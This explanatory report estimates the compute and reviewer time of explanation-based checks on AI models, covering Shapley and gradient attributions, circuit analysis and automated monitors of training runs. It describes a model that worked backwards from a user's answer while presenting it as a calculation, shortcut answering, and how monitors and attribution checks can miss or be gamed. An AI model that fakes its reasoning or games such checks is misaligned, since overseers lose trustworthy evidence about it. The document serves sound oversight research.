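# What explanation-based checks cost during AI model development: computing, analyst time and human review

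## The checks, and how their cost is counted

An explanation-based check tests how an AI model reached an output, as well as whether the output is right. The tester takes evidence of how the model reached its answer, either its written reasoning or a measurement of its internal activity, and compares it with how a competent person would reason about the same question. Developers can run these checks during training, while there is still time to change the model. Most tests are simpler and use a program to compare final answers with an answer key. These tests take few resources, but they cannot distinguish a correct answer reached by sound reasoning from one reached by a trick.

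### A right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray, a question about it and five possible diagnoses, and picks the correct one. A radiologist would pick the same option because of something visible in the X-ray, but the model may have picked it because it was the longest. Length predicts the answer on an exam where the true option is worded more carefully than the false ones, but it is no help in diagnosing hospital patients.

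*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can score using such shortcuts. On medical image questions, a panel of 13 model configurations averaged 62.63% with the full question, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. The team then edited 306 questions so that the correct option no longer stood out by its length, without changing the image, the question or the medical content. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. The models' choices shifted towards the wrong options that the team had edited and away from those it had not, as one would expect if the models had been using length as a cue, though the new wording may also have made the edited options more plausible.

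The model's written reasoning may not reveal the shortcut. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of the time questions about images without providing the images. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average and confidently described images that did not exist. The same team trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

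Text-only questions have the same problem. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) covers open models taking the Spanish entrance exam for medical residency. The models often reached a correct answer by ruling out a wrong option for a bad reason. One such reason contradicted the textbook fact that pulmonary fibrosis causes clubbing of the fingers. The models were about as confident in these answers as in soundly reasoned ones, so reviewers can't save effort by checking confidence scores instead of reasons. The language model that graded the reasons also made mistakes. On one negatively worded option, it marked three of the four models wrong even though they gave the same reason as the physician.

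### Training, episodes and checkpoints

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over a huge body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. Fine-tuning on chosen examples usually follows, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. A training episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the final answer and its reward. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely.

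The scoring rule usually depends little on the model's reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose reward depended on the correctness and format of its final answer. The developers deliberately put no constraint on its reasoning. Under such a rule, a correct answer reached by picking the longest option receives the same reward as one reached by reading the X-ray.

That run also gives an idea of how many episodes there are to check. Each of its 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million episodes, each with room for tens of thousands of tokens. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a smaller experiment on how models use tools, still produced 640,000 episodes in 500 steps.

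A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports saving one every 20 steps over runs of 1,000 to 2,000 steps, which gives 50 to 100 checkpoints per full run. Testers can work on a checkpoint while the run continues. But each checkpoint is a slightly different model, and a shortcut absent at step 200 may be present at step 800, so a developer needs to repeat its checks as training goes on. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company tracking signs of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intend) across the steps of reinforcement learning, and using them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The company also requires a safety review before a model advances to its next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier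 AI risk* (2026).

A check can use cases from the episodes themselves, which exist anyway, so the developer only has to examine them. It can also use test prompts that someone gives to a checkpoint, which require an extra run of the model as well as examination.

### Five kinds of check

Input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For the X-ray question, a high score on the wording of the options and a low one on the image would expose the shortcut. Some attribution methods need one or two runs of the model, while others, such as Shapley values, need a great many.

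Circuit analysis identifies the components inside a model, and the connections between them, that produced an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model completed the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a representation of Texas became active and led to Austin, much as a person would reason, although a more direct shortcut also contributed. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, the answer became Sacramento. In a less reassuring case, the model needed a cosine that it had no means of calculating. It took the user's own answer from the prompt and worked backwards to an intermediate step that would lead there, though its written answer looked like a calculation.

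Step labels are experts' judgements of individual steps in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians correct the error labels on steps of medical reasoning, and a correction takes effect only if at least two of three language models find it justified. In automated reading, another language model reads the traces and flags suspicious ones. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argues for this partly on the grounds that having people monitor an agent's actions "almost certainly won't scale", since nobody can practically review 10,000 lines of complex code. In human review, a person reads the flagged cases, or a random few, and decides whether the reasoning is sound.

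Unlike attribution and circuit analysis, the other checks mostly depend on what the model wrote about itself. Such accounts can be unreliable, as Asadi and colleagues showed with examples of models describing imaginary X-rays.

### The cost formula

All of these checks fit one formula:

> total cost = fixed cost + number of cases × (machine cost per case + share sent to people × human time per case)

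The fixed cost is what the developer spends once on a model or method, before the first case. Lindsey and colleagues had to train an auxiliary network with 30 million features (units that respond to recognisable patterns) before they could trace any prompts this way. They trained another, with 10 million features, for a second model. The fixed cost is a tiny share of the total over a billion cases, but it may be most of the total over forty prompts. It is no longer fixed if every checkpoint needs its own network.

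The number of cases is the number of outputs or episodes that the check examines, and the machine cost per case is the computing it adds to each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI monitoring system that inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything doubtful to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing it monitors, so a check of this kind adds computing in proportion to the size of the run.

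The share of traces sent to people is 1 when physicians label every trace. When an automated reader goes first, the share is the fraction it flags, plus any unflagged traces the developer adds to test it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI does something similar between two automated stages. Classifiers that take little compute screen most activity first, and a random 5% of what they let through still goes to a model-based reviewer. Reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models go straight to that reviewer.

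Human time per case, the minutes or hours a qualified person needs, is the hardest part of the cost to reduce. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a language model scored how many of the steps in clinicians' written reasoning reappeared in a model's rationale, and physicians compared rationales directly on only 30 cases.

The formula mixes units, since computing is measured in FLOPs (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and human work in hours. The two can be added only by converting both to money. Because the price of computing changes from year to year while a physician's reading speed stays the same, it is safer to count them separately.

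Review time depends heavily on the share of episodes that people read. Assuming ten minutes per episode, reviewers would need about 890,000 hours to read all 5.3 million episodes of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, or some 490 person-years at 1,800 hours each. If an automated reader sends them only one episode in a thousand, they would need about 890 hours, or half a person-year. This saving is useful only if the automated reader selects the episodes that need human review.

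### Coverage

A price per case means little until one knows how many cases the developer can afford. Coverage is the share of a model's outputs or episodes that a check examines, and for a given budget it follows from the formula:

> coverage = (budget − fixed cost) ÷ (all cases × full cost per case)

The full cost per case is the total price, in money, of everything inside the brackets of the first formula. Coverage cannot exceed 1. Once the fixed cost is paid, a check that costs a thousand times as much per case covers a thousandth as many cases for the same money. If that is only a small sample, the check is a spot check.

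Low coverage matters most when the fault is rare. A shortcut that turns up in one episode out of 10,000 would appear about 530 times in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, but a reviewer who reads 300 episodes at random will most likely see none of them. OpenAI says of its own monitoring that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It adds that monitors can also miss misbehaviour. Full coverage would not fix that, because an automated reader that accepts every imaginary X-ray will find nothing even if it reads every trace.

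Developers tend to combine automated checks with expert review. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent model updates, and "deep dives" by experts to check that those evaluations measure the right things.

### Counting the computing

A forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output, takes about 2*N* floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token for a model with *N* parameters. This rule of thumb works because nearly all the computation is multiplication by matrices of parameters, and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

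A backward pass runs through the model in reverse and computes gradients, which express how a small change in each number would alter the result. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each matrix needs two multiplications of the original size in this pass, one for the gradient of the parameters and one for the gradient passed back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes 4*N* operations per token, and adding the forward pass's 2*N* gives 6*N* for training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, uses the same rule in its estimates, but notes that with small batches the backward pass can take closer to three times as much computing as the forward pass, rather than twice as much.

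*N* has to be the number of active parameters, because many recent models divide parts of their layers into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for any one token, because each token passes through 8 of 256 experts. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. By the 6*N* rule, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Using the total number of parameters would have made the estimate more than thirty times as high.

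PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* cites a European Commission example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens is given as 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. The rule gives the same figure, since 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion is about 7.5 × 10²².

The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. How To Scale Your Model puts the omitted work at *T*/(8*D*) of the rest, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens and *D* is the width of the model's layers. At a width of 8,192, the omitted work adds about 1.5% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is small enough to ignore. At around 64,000 tokens it equals the rest of the computation, so the rule's estimate is too low for very long episodes.

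### The illustrative model

Comparing the checks needs one model to apply them to. The model in the table is invented, with round numbers.

| Quantity | How it arises | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | assumed | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | assumed | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × parameters × tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| Prompt length | assumed | 1,000 tokens |
| Forward pass on one prompt | 2 × parameters × tokens | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs |
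| Backward pass on one prompt | 4 × parameters × tokens | 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs |

Its training compute is about two and a half times the estimate for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. It also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The training run uses as much compute as 60 billion forward passes on such prompts. If the invented model went through as many reinforcement learning episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 1,000 tokens each, one extra forward pass over every episode would take about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 0.01% of the training compute. If each episode had 32,768 tokens, the maximum for most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, the share would be about 0.3%, not counting the extra compute for attention.

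## Shapley values and other input attributions

A tester can use input attribution as a check by comparing the scores with the parts of the prompt a competent person would rely on, such as the image in the X-ray question or the passages an expert highlights. Some methods for calculating these scores require several hundred times as much computation as others, and the methods that require the least do not always agree with those that require the most.

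### The Shapley value, worked by hand

The simplest way to test whether part of an input matters is to remove it and see whether the output changes. This fails when two parts carry the same cue. If the question and the options both give away the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a part's effect over every combination of the other parts. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

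For a prompt with *n* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is a sum over every coalition *S* that does not contain *i*:

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

A coalition *S* is the set of parts the tester keeps while removing or masking the rest, and |*S*| is the number of parts in it. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it receives only those parts, for example the probability it gives to the correct option. The second bracket is the change in score when part *i* joins the coalition. The first bracket is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the members of *S* would come before *i* if the parts were added in random order.

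Suppose the X-ray question has three parts: the image, the question text and the wording of the options. Removing the wording means rewriting the options so that none of them stands out by length. Three parts have eight coalitions, with these invented results:

| Parts the model receives | Probability of the correct option |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Image | 26% |
| Question | 26% |
| Wording | 50% |
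| Image and question | 44% |
| Image and wording | 56% |
| Question and wording | 68% |
| All three | 80% |

Each part's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the points it adds to every combination of the other parts. The weight is 1/3 when the part is used alone, 1/6 when it joins one other part, and 1/3 when it joins both. The image adds 6 points alone, 18 to the question, 6 to the wording and 12 to the two together, so its Shapley value is 6/3 + 18/6 + 6/6 + 12/3 = 10 points. The same calculation gives 16 points for the question and 34 for the wording.

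The three values add up to 60 points, the full rise from 20% to 80%. More than half of that rise comes from the wording and only a sixth from the image, so the model got the right answer mostly for the wrong reason. Removing one part at a time from the full prompt would have given 12, 24 and 36 points, which add up to 72, more than the actual rise.

### Why exact values are out of reach

Each part is either present or absent, so *n* parts have 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten parts and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, distinguish two ways of doing the full calculation. A program that follows the formula literally runs the model about *n* × 2ⁿ times, or about 10,240 times for ten parts, because it evaluates the same coalition again for each part. A program that stores every result needs only 2ⁿ runs.

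Storing results also addresses a problem specific to language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. When the scores are summed, the value of each intermediate coalition is both added and subtracted, and it cancels out only if it is the same both times. If the model generates a new answer each time, the scores may not add up to the total. Reusing the first answer fixes the sum but makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition gives steadier scores but multiplies the number of runs.

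### Estimating Shapley values with fewer runs

Permutation sampling puts the parts in a random order, adds them one at a time and records the change at each step. In the example, adding the wording, then the image, then the question gives 30 points to the wording, 6 to the image and 24 to the question. Averaging each part's points over all six orders gives the Shapley values, and averaging over a random few gives an estimate. Each order takes one run per part. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller calculated in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (2021) that 20 orders of a 512-token input take 10,240 runs.

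KernelSHAP uses a regression instead. The tester draws a sample of coalitions, runs the model on each, and records which parts were present. A linear model then approximates the results as a baseline plus a fixed amount for each part present, and those amounts are the estimated Shapley values. For this to work, a coalition of *k* parts must have the weight

> (n − 1) ÷ [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly, and this makes the scores add up. The tester can choose any number of coalitions, but a prompt with more parts needs more of them, since each part adds an unknown to the regression.

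A sliding window calculates exact Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time while the rest stays in place. The window then moves by one part, and each part's final score is its average over the windows that contained it. Ten parts and a window of three take 64 runs. Naudot and colleagues show that the scores may not add up to the prompt's total effect, and that two parts with identical effects can receive different scores. A window can also miss a cue that appears at both ends of a long prompt, because one copy is always present while the window covers the other.

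Grouping tokens into larger units also reduces the number of runs. FeatureSHAP, which Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, uses units that a programmer would recognise, such as a requirement or a block of code. In theory, grouping 200 tokens into 8 units cuts the number of coalitions from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. The team still describes the running time as non-trivial, partly because another program has to score every altered output. For one of their tests, they dropped inputs with more than 12 units because exact values would have taken too long to compute, which excluded about 13% of one benchmark and 6% of the other. Grouping also limits what a check can find. If one unit contains both the medical content of an option and its length, the unit's score cannot separate the two.

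Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, keep the number of model runs proportional to the number of units in the input. One of their methods is a variant of LIME, an older technique that fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input. LIME normally uses thousands of copies regardless of input length, while the variant can give good results with five or ten per unit. For long documents, they score large units such as paragraphs first, then score sentences and words only within the high-scoring units.

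### Gradient methods

A tester with access to the model's internals does not have to remove anything. One backward pass computes how a tiny change in each part of the input would alter the output, for all parts at once. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the input itself:

> scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here *F* is the output and *xᵢ* is one of the numbers that represent a token inside the model. A token's score is the sum of the scores of all its numbers.

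This method's weakness is that it measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the model's confidence rises with the strength of a cue until the cue reaches half strength, then stays at its maximum. At full strength, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the cue gets no credit, even though it produced the whole answer.

Integrated gradients solves this by starting from a blank baseline *x′* and moving to the real input in *m* equal steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

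> scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

In the example, the gradient is positive over the first half of the path, so the cue gets credit. With enough steps, the scores also add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues cite 20 to 300 steps as the number usually needed. SmoothGrad repeats this kind of calculation on several copies of the input with random noise added, then averages the results.

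Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its score among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. This takes one forward and one backward pass. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a common version gives the same result as gradient times input on simple networks whose units only set negative values to zero and add no constants. Language models need additional rules for their attention and normalisation steps. Circuit analysis also uses gradients to score components inside a model.

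| Method | Passes per explanation | 10 parts | 512 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley, results not stored | n × 2ⁿ forward | 10,240 | Infeasible |
| Exact Shapley, results stored | 2ⁿ forward | 1,024 | Infeasible |
| Permutation sampling, 20 orders | 20n forward | 200 | 10,240 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | Up to 2,000 forward | 1,024 at most | 2,000 |
| LIME variant, 10 copies per part | 10n forward | 100 | 5,120 |
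| Sliding window of 3 parts | 8 × (n − 2) forward | 64 | 4,080 |
| Removing one part at a time | n + 1 forward | 11 | 513 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 | 100 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 2 |

### What researchers have paid

Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 common adjectives in a prompt changed the accuracy of five language models. This took 57,000 calls per model (285 exam questions with 200 coalitions of adjectives each), or 285,000 in total. Two follow-up studies, on the position of the adjectives and on how they interact, raised the total to about 1,425,000. The position study tested only five adjectives per model, which have 32 possible coalitions, but drew 100 samples for every question and prompt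 template. Running each coalition once would have taken about a third of that study's calls, though repeated draws help average out randomness in the answers.

Malmqvist describes this as a one-time cost per model, since prompt writers can reuse the results. A tester could reuse much less, because when the same method was applied to two of the models on a second benchmark, the new ranking of adjectives had almost no correlation with the old one (0.002 for one model and 0.019 for the other). The tester would probably have to repeat the check for each type of task, and perhaps for each checkpoint.

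The number of passes can be a poor guide to how much computing time gradient methods take in practice. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) studied which words of a story help a language model's internal activity predict the brain scans of people reading it. Most of their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. On single H100 GPUs, the attributions took about 1,890 hours with gradient times input, 1,148 with 20-step integrated gradients and 1,301 with SmoothGrad.

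Gradient times input, the simplest method, appears to be the slowest, partly because the team applied it to two sets of brain scans and the other methods to one. On the shared set, it took about 1,140 hours in total, almost the same as integrated gradients, which needs 20 times as many passes. For the model Gemma-2B, gradient times input took 208 hours and integrated gradients less than four. Differences in software or set-up must have affected the times more than the number of passes did. The time also depended heavily on which output the team chose to explain. Attributing the models' ordinary next-word predictions took only about 40 hours in all.

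### Long prompts, written answers and hidden probabilities

Removal methods need more computing for longer prompts because there are more parts to remove and each run processes more tokens. If every token counts as a part, doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the computing for permutation sampling. The computing for gradient methods only doubles, as long as attention remains a small share of it.

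The Shapley formula needs a number for each coalition, but a language model produces text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe two solutions. If the tester can see the model's token probabilities, each coalition needs only one forward pass. The tester runs the altered prompt with the original answer and averages the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the provider returns only text, the model has to write a new answer for every coalition, one token at a time, and another program measures how similar it is to the original. The team found that some of these similarity measures lead to much the same explanations as the probabilities do.

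Developers can see the probabilities and gradients of their own models, so hidden probabilities are mainly an obstacle for outside testers. Reasoning models take a lot of computing for developers and outside testers alike because, as Naudot and colleagues point out, each call includes the model's internal "thinking". A tester who wants to know which part of the prompt led to the answer cannot simply reuse the old reasoning trace, because the altered prompt might produce a different one.

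Better engineering can save some of the computing time. In 2023, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues published *TextGenSHAP*, a faster way to calculate Shapley values for questions about long documents. It scores whole documents first, then examines the words only in those that matter. It also stores the model's earlier answers, so the model can often confirm a repeated answer in one step instead of generating it again. On one A100 GPU, with ten documents and 100 random orders, the time for one explanation fell from 20.3 hours to 1.10 hours for the model T5-XXL, and from 12.3 hours to 10 minutes for the smaller T5-large. For a model that processes each document separately, the time to score whole documents fell from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds. At the T5-XXL speed, a million explanations would still take 1.1 million hours on one such GPU.

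### One million explanations

The table shows four of these methods applied to the invented 200-billion-parameter model, with 1,000-token prompts. The calculations assume that the tester explains the probability of a single output token and that masked parts still take up space in the prompt.

| Method | FLOPs per explanation | FLOPs for one million | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
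| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²³ | 3.3% |
| Exact Shapley, 8 grouped parts | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 1 × 10²³ | 0.4% |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²² | 0.25% |
| Gradient times input | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.005% |

The two gradient methods could take about a third less computation, because attribution does not need the parameter gradients, which take up half of the backward pass.

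These shares are low because the training run is so large. Schwarzenberg and colleagues found that, for a small classifier trained on 100,000 examples for ten rounds, 195 Shapley explanations would take more passes than training. For the invented model, it would take 30 million explanations to exceed training.

Input attributions take much more compute on long reasoning traces, because explaining every token separately requires one backward pass per token, and each pass covers the prompt and all of the trace up to that point. For a million traces of 10,000 tokens, even gradient times input would take about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, twice the training compute.

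Removal methods do better here if the tester can see the token probabilities. One forward pass over the altered prompt and the original trace gives the probability of every token in the trace. Testing 2,000 coalitions for each of a million traces would therefore take about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 37% of the training compute. But this measures only the influence of parts of the prompt, not of earlier steps in the trace.

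If the model instead has to write a new trace for every coalition, the compute needed depends on how long it reasons. At 32,768 tokens, the limit for most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a million explanations with 2,000 coalitions each would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. This is more than the whole training run used, even without counting the extra compute for attention.

### Explaining a large model through a cheaper one

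*Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2025) proposes computing explanations on a cheap model and applying them to an expensive one. It estimates that a LIME explanation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 5,000 altered prompts of 1,000 tokens each, costs $12.50. At that price, a million explanations would cost $12.5 million. With a 7-billion-parameter stand-in, a million KernelSHAP explanations for the invented model would take about 0.1% of that model's training compute, down from 3.3%.

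The team used LIME and KernelSHAP to make explanations for 12 models, with 1,000 altered prompts for each. They then measured how well an explanation from one model predicted another model's answers to altered prompts. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, LIME explanations from the small model Qwen2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 97% as well as GPT-4o's own explanations did. On exam questions, the figure was 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 64% rose to 83% when the team kept only the questions on which Qwen2.5-0.5B and GPT-4o gave the same answer.

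Such results are encouraging for tasks where every competent model relies on the same words. But explanation-based checks are meant to find exceptions, such as a shortcut that one model learned in training. If the smaller model never learned the shortcut, its explanation will look sound. Keeping only the questions on which the models agree does not solve this, since two models can choose the same option for different reasons. The smaller model also stays fixed while the large one trains, so its explanation of a prompt will be the same at step 800 as at step 200, even if the large model has learned a shortcut in between.

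Some of the team's results suggest that their scores partly measure something other than faithfulness to a particular model. On written answers, explanations from Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 12.5% higher than GPT-4o's own. Another model can hardly explain GPT-4o better than GPT-4o itself, so either the estimates contain a lot of error, or the score mostly depends on finding words that would matter to any model. In a practical test, the team used explanations to decide which examples to delete from a prompt for the large model DeepSeek V3. With Qwen2.5-7B's explanations, they could delete 83–96% as many examples as with DeepSeek V3's own, but random deletion already achieved 59–84%.

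Another reason for caution is that, in Malmqvist's study, the rankings of influential adjectives had correlations close to zero between models from different developers. The correlation between OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4o-mini was 0.44. The word "academic" was among the most helpful for o3 but the most harmful for gpt-4o-mini. Errors in the estimates would also lower the correlations, so the models may be more alike than these figures suggest.

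Another kind of substitute is a network trained to predict the scores of a compute-intensive method. Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained several, each of which produces an explanation in one forward pass. Of the four examples they show, two are close to the originals and two contain prominent errors. One of these gave a strongly negative score to the word "tormented", which the original method had not highlighted. Training such a network also requires explanations from the original method, about 100,000 in one experiment. Computing 100,000 KernelSHAP explanations would take 0.33% of the invented model's training compute. If each checkpoint needed a new set, ten checkpoints would take as much compute as a million direct explanations.

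### Fewer samples, rougher scores

In the X-ray example, the image's true value is 10 points, but a single random order can give 6, 12 or 18, with a typical error of about 4.5 points. Averaging 20 random orders reduces the error to 1 point, and averaging 80 reduces it to half a point. In general, halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The wording gets far more credit than the image in all six orders, so any one of them would have exposed the shortcut. But a single order could mislead a tester who wanted to compare the image with the question, since the image ranks ahead of the question in two of the six. A check for gross errors can therefore use far fewer samples than a precise ranking.

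Malmqvist's study estimated 100 values from 200 coalitions per question, and scored each answer only as right or wrong. The effects of the top ten adjectives for each model were statistically significant, while those in the middle of the ranking were noisier. Even the top of the ranking may be partly due to chance. For the model phi-3, the ten most influential adjectives accounted for 13% of the total influence, compared with 10% if all 100 adjectives were equally influential.

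### Do the scores reflect what the model computes?

More samples make an estimate more accurate, but the quantity being estimated may still describe the model poorly. Removal methods test the model on prompts with parts missing, which it may treat differently from ordinary prompts. The result also depends on what replaces the missing parts. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. A tester therefore cannot assume that gradient times input approximates the Shapley value with less computation.

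One way to test the scores is to replace the highest-ranked words and see whether the output gets worse. When Proietti and colleagues did this for next-word prediction, the models' errors rose substantially, while replacing the same number of random words had little effect. The test was less clear for predicting brain scans, because replacing random words also made those predictions much worse. The team also found a wave-like pattern in the scores for Llama3.2-1B when they used gradient times input and integrated gradients, but not when they used SmoothGrad. A tester who used only one of these methods could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how that model processes text.

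Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts, kept the cases where the output did not change, and checked whether the inserted text scored near zero. When the text came from other prompts in the same benchmark, FeatureSHAP gave it average scores of 0.009 to 0.035. GPT-5-mini did about as well, with averages of 0.014 to 0.031, by guessing the scores from only the prompt and the output. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a method follows the model's computation.

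Asking the model which parts of the prompt mattered takes only one more call. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that even when a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 produced these self-explanations, they were less faithful than scores from the researchers' removal methods.

Using attributions during training carries a further risk. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that people can manipulate a model so that its attributions show almost anything while its predictions barely change. If a developer rewarded a model for attributions that look sensible, training might produce them without removing the shortcut.

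Even perfectly accurate scores would only show which parts of the input mattered. In the cosine example, where Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer, a high score for that answer would be a useful warning. But the answer would also score high if the model had done the calculation properly and used the answer only to check the result.

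## Computing a circuit

Circuit analysis can show how the model got from the prompt to the answer, which input attributions cannot. A computer trains a feature dictionary, runs the prompt, computes how strongly the features influenced one another and the answer, prunes the weak influences, and describes the remaining features in words. An analyst then groups related features and interprets the resulting graph.

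### Training a feature dictionary

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. A feature dictionary is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. In a sparse autoencoder, one common kind, the calculation is:

> z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here *h* is the model's activations at one point, *z* is the list of features, σ is a simple non-linear function and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to bring *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping few features active.

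A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. This makes influences easier to compute. As Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Insights*, the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one is:

> influence = earlier feature's activation × (its output weights · the later feature's input weights)

The part in brackets is the same for every prompt, so a program can compute it once. More accurate versions add a correction for the attention and normalisation steps in between. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature contributes to its own layer and all later ones.

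These dictionaries can be larger than the models they describe. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) used a public cross-layer transcoder with 524,288 features for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Each feature has 2,048 input weights, plus 2,048 output weights for every layer it contributes to (8.5 on average). The transcoder therefore has about 10 billion parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model.

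Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a suite of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Training the suite took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, according to its technical report. By the 6*N* rule, this is around 15% of the compute for training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A developer would need only part of such a suite, since it covers several models, locations and dictionary sizes. Gemma Scope 2, the successor, covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. It has more than a trillion parameters in total, and producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

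The fixed amount of computing for a frontier model depends mainly on the type of dictionary and the amount of training text. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) describe training transcoders on 100 million tokens for each model, with eight features per unit of width. The table applies that ratio to the invented 200-billion-parameter model, assuming 80 layers of conventional proportions, and gives about 9 million features, close to the 10 million in the smaller of Lindsey and colleagues' dictionaries.

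| Dictionary | Parameters | Share of training compute, 100 million tokens | Share of training compute, 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcoder per layer | 270 billion | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 5.5 trillion | 0.014% | 1.4% |

The calculation counts every weight at every token. Software that skips inactive features would need less compute.

A trained dictionary still misses part of the model's activity. Uddin and colleagues report that 15–20% of the variation is unexplained, and their transcoders leave out the attention heads, which move information between tokens. A shortcut that runs through the missing part may not appear in the graph.

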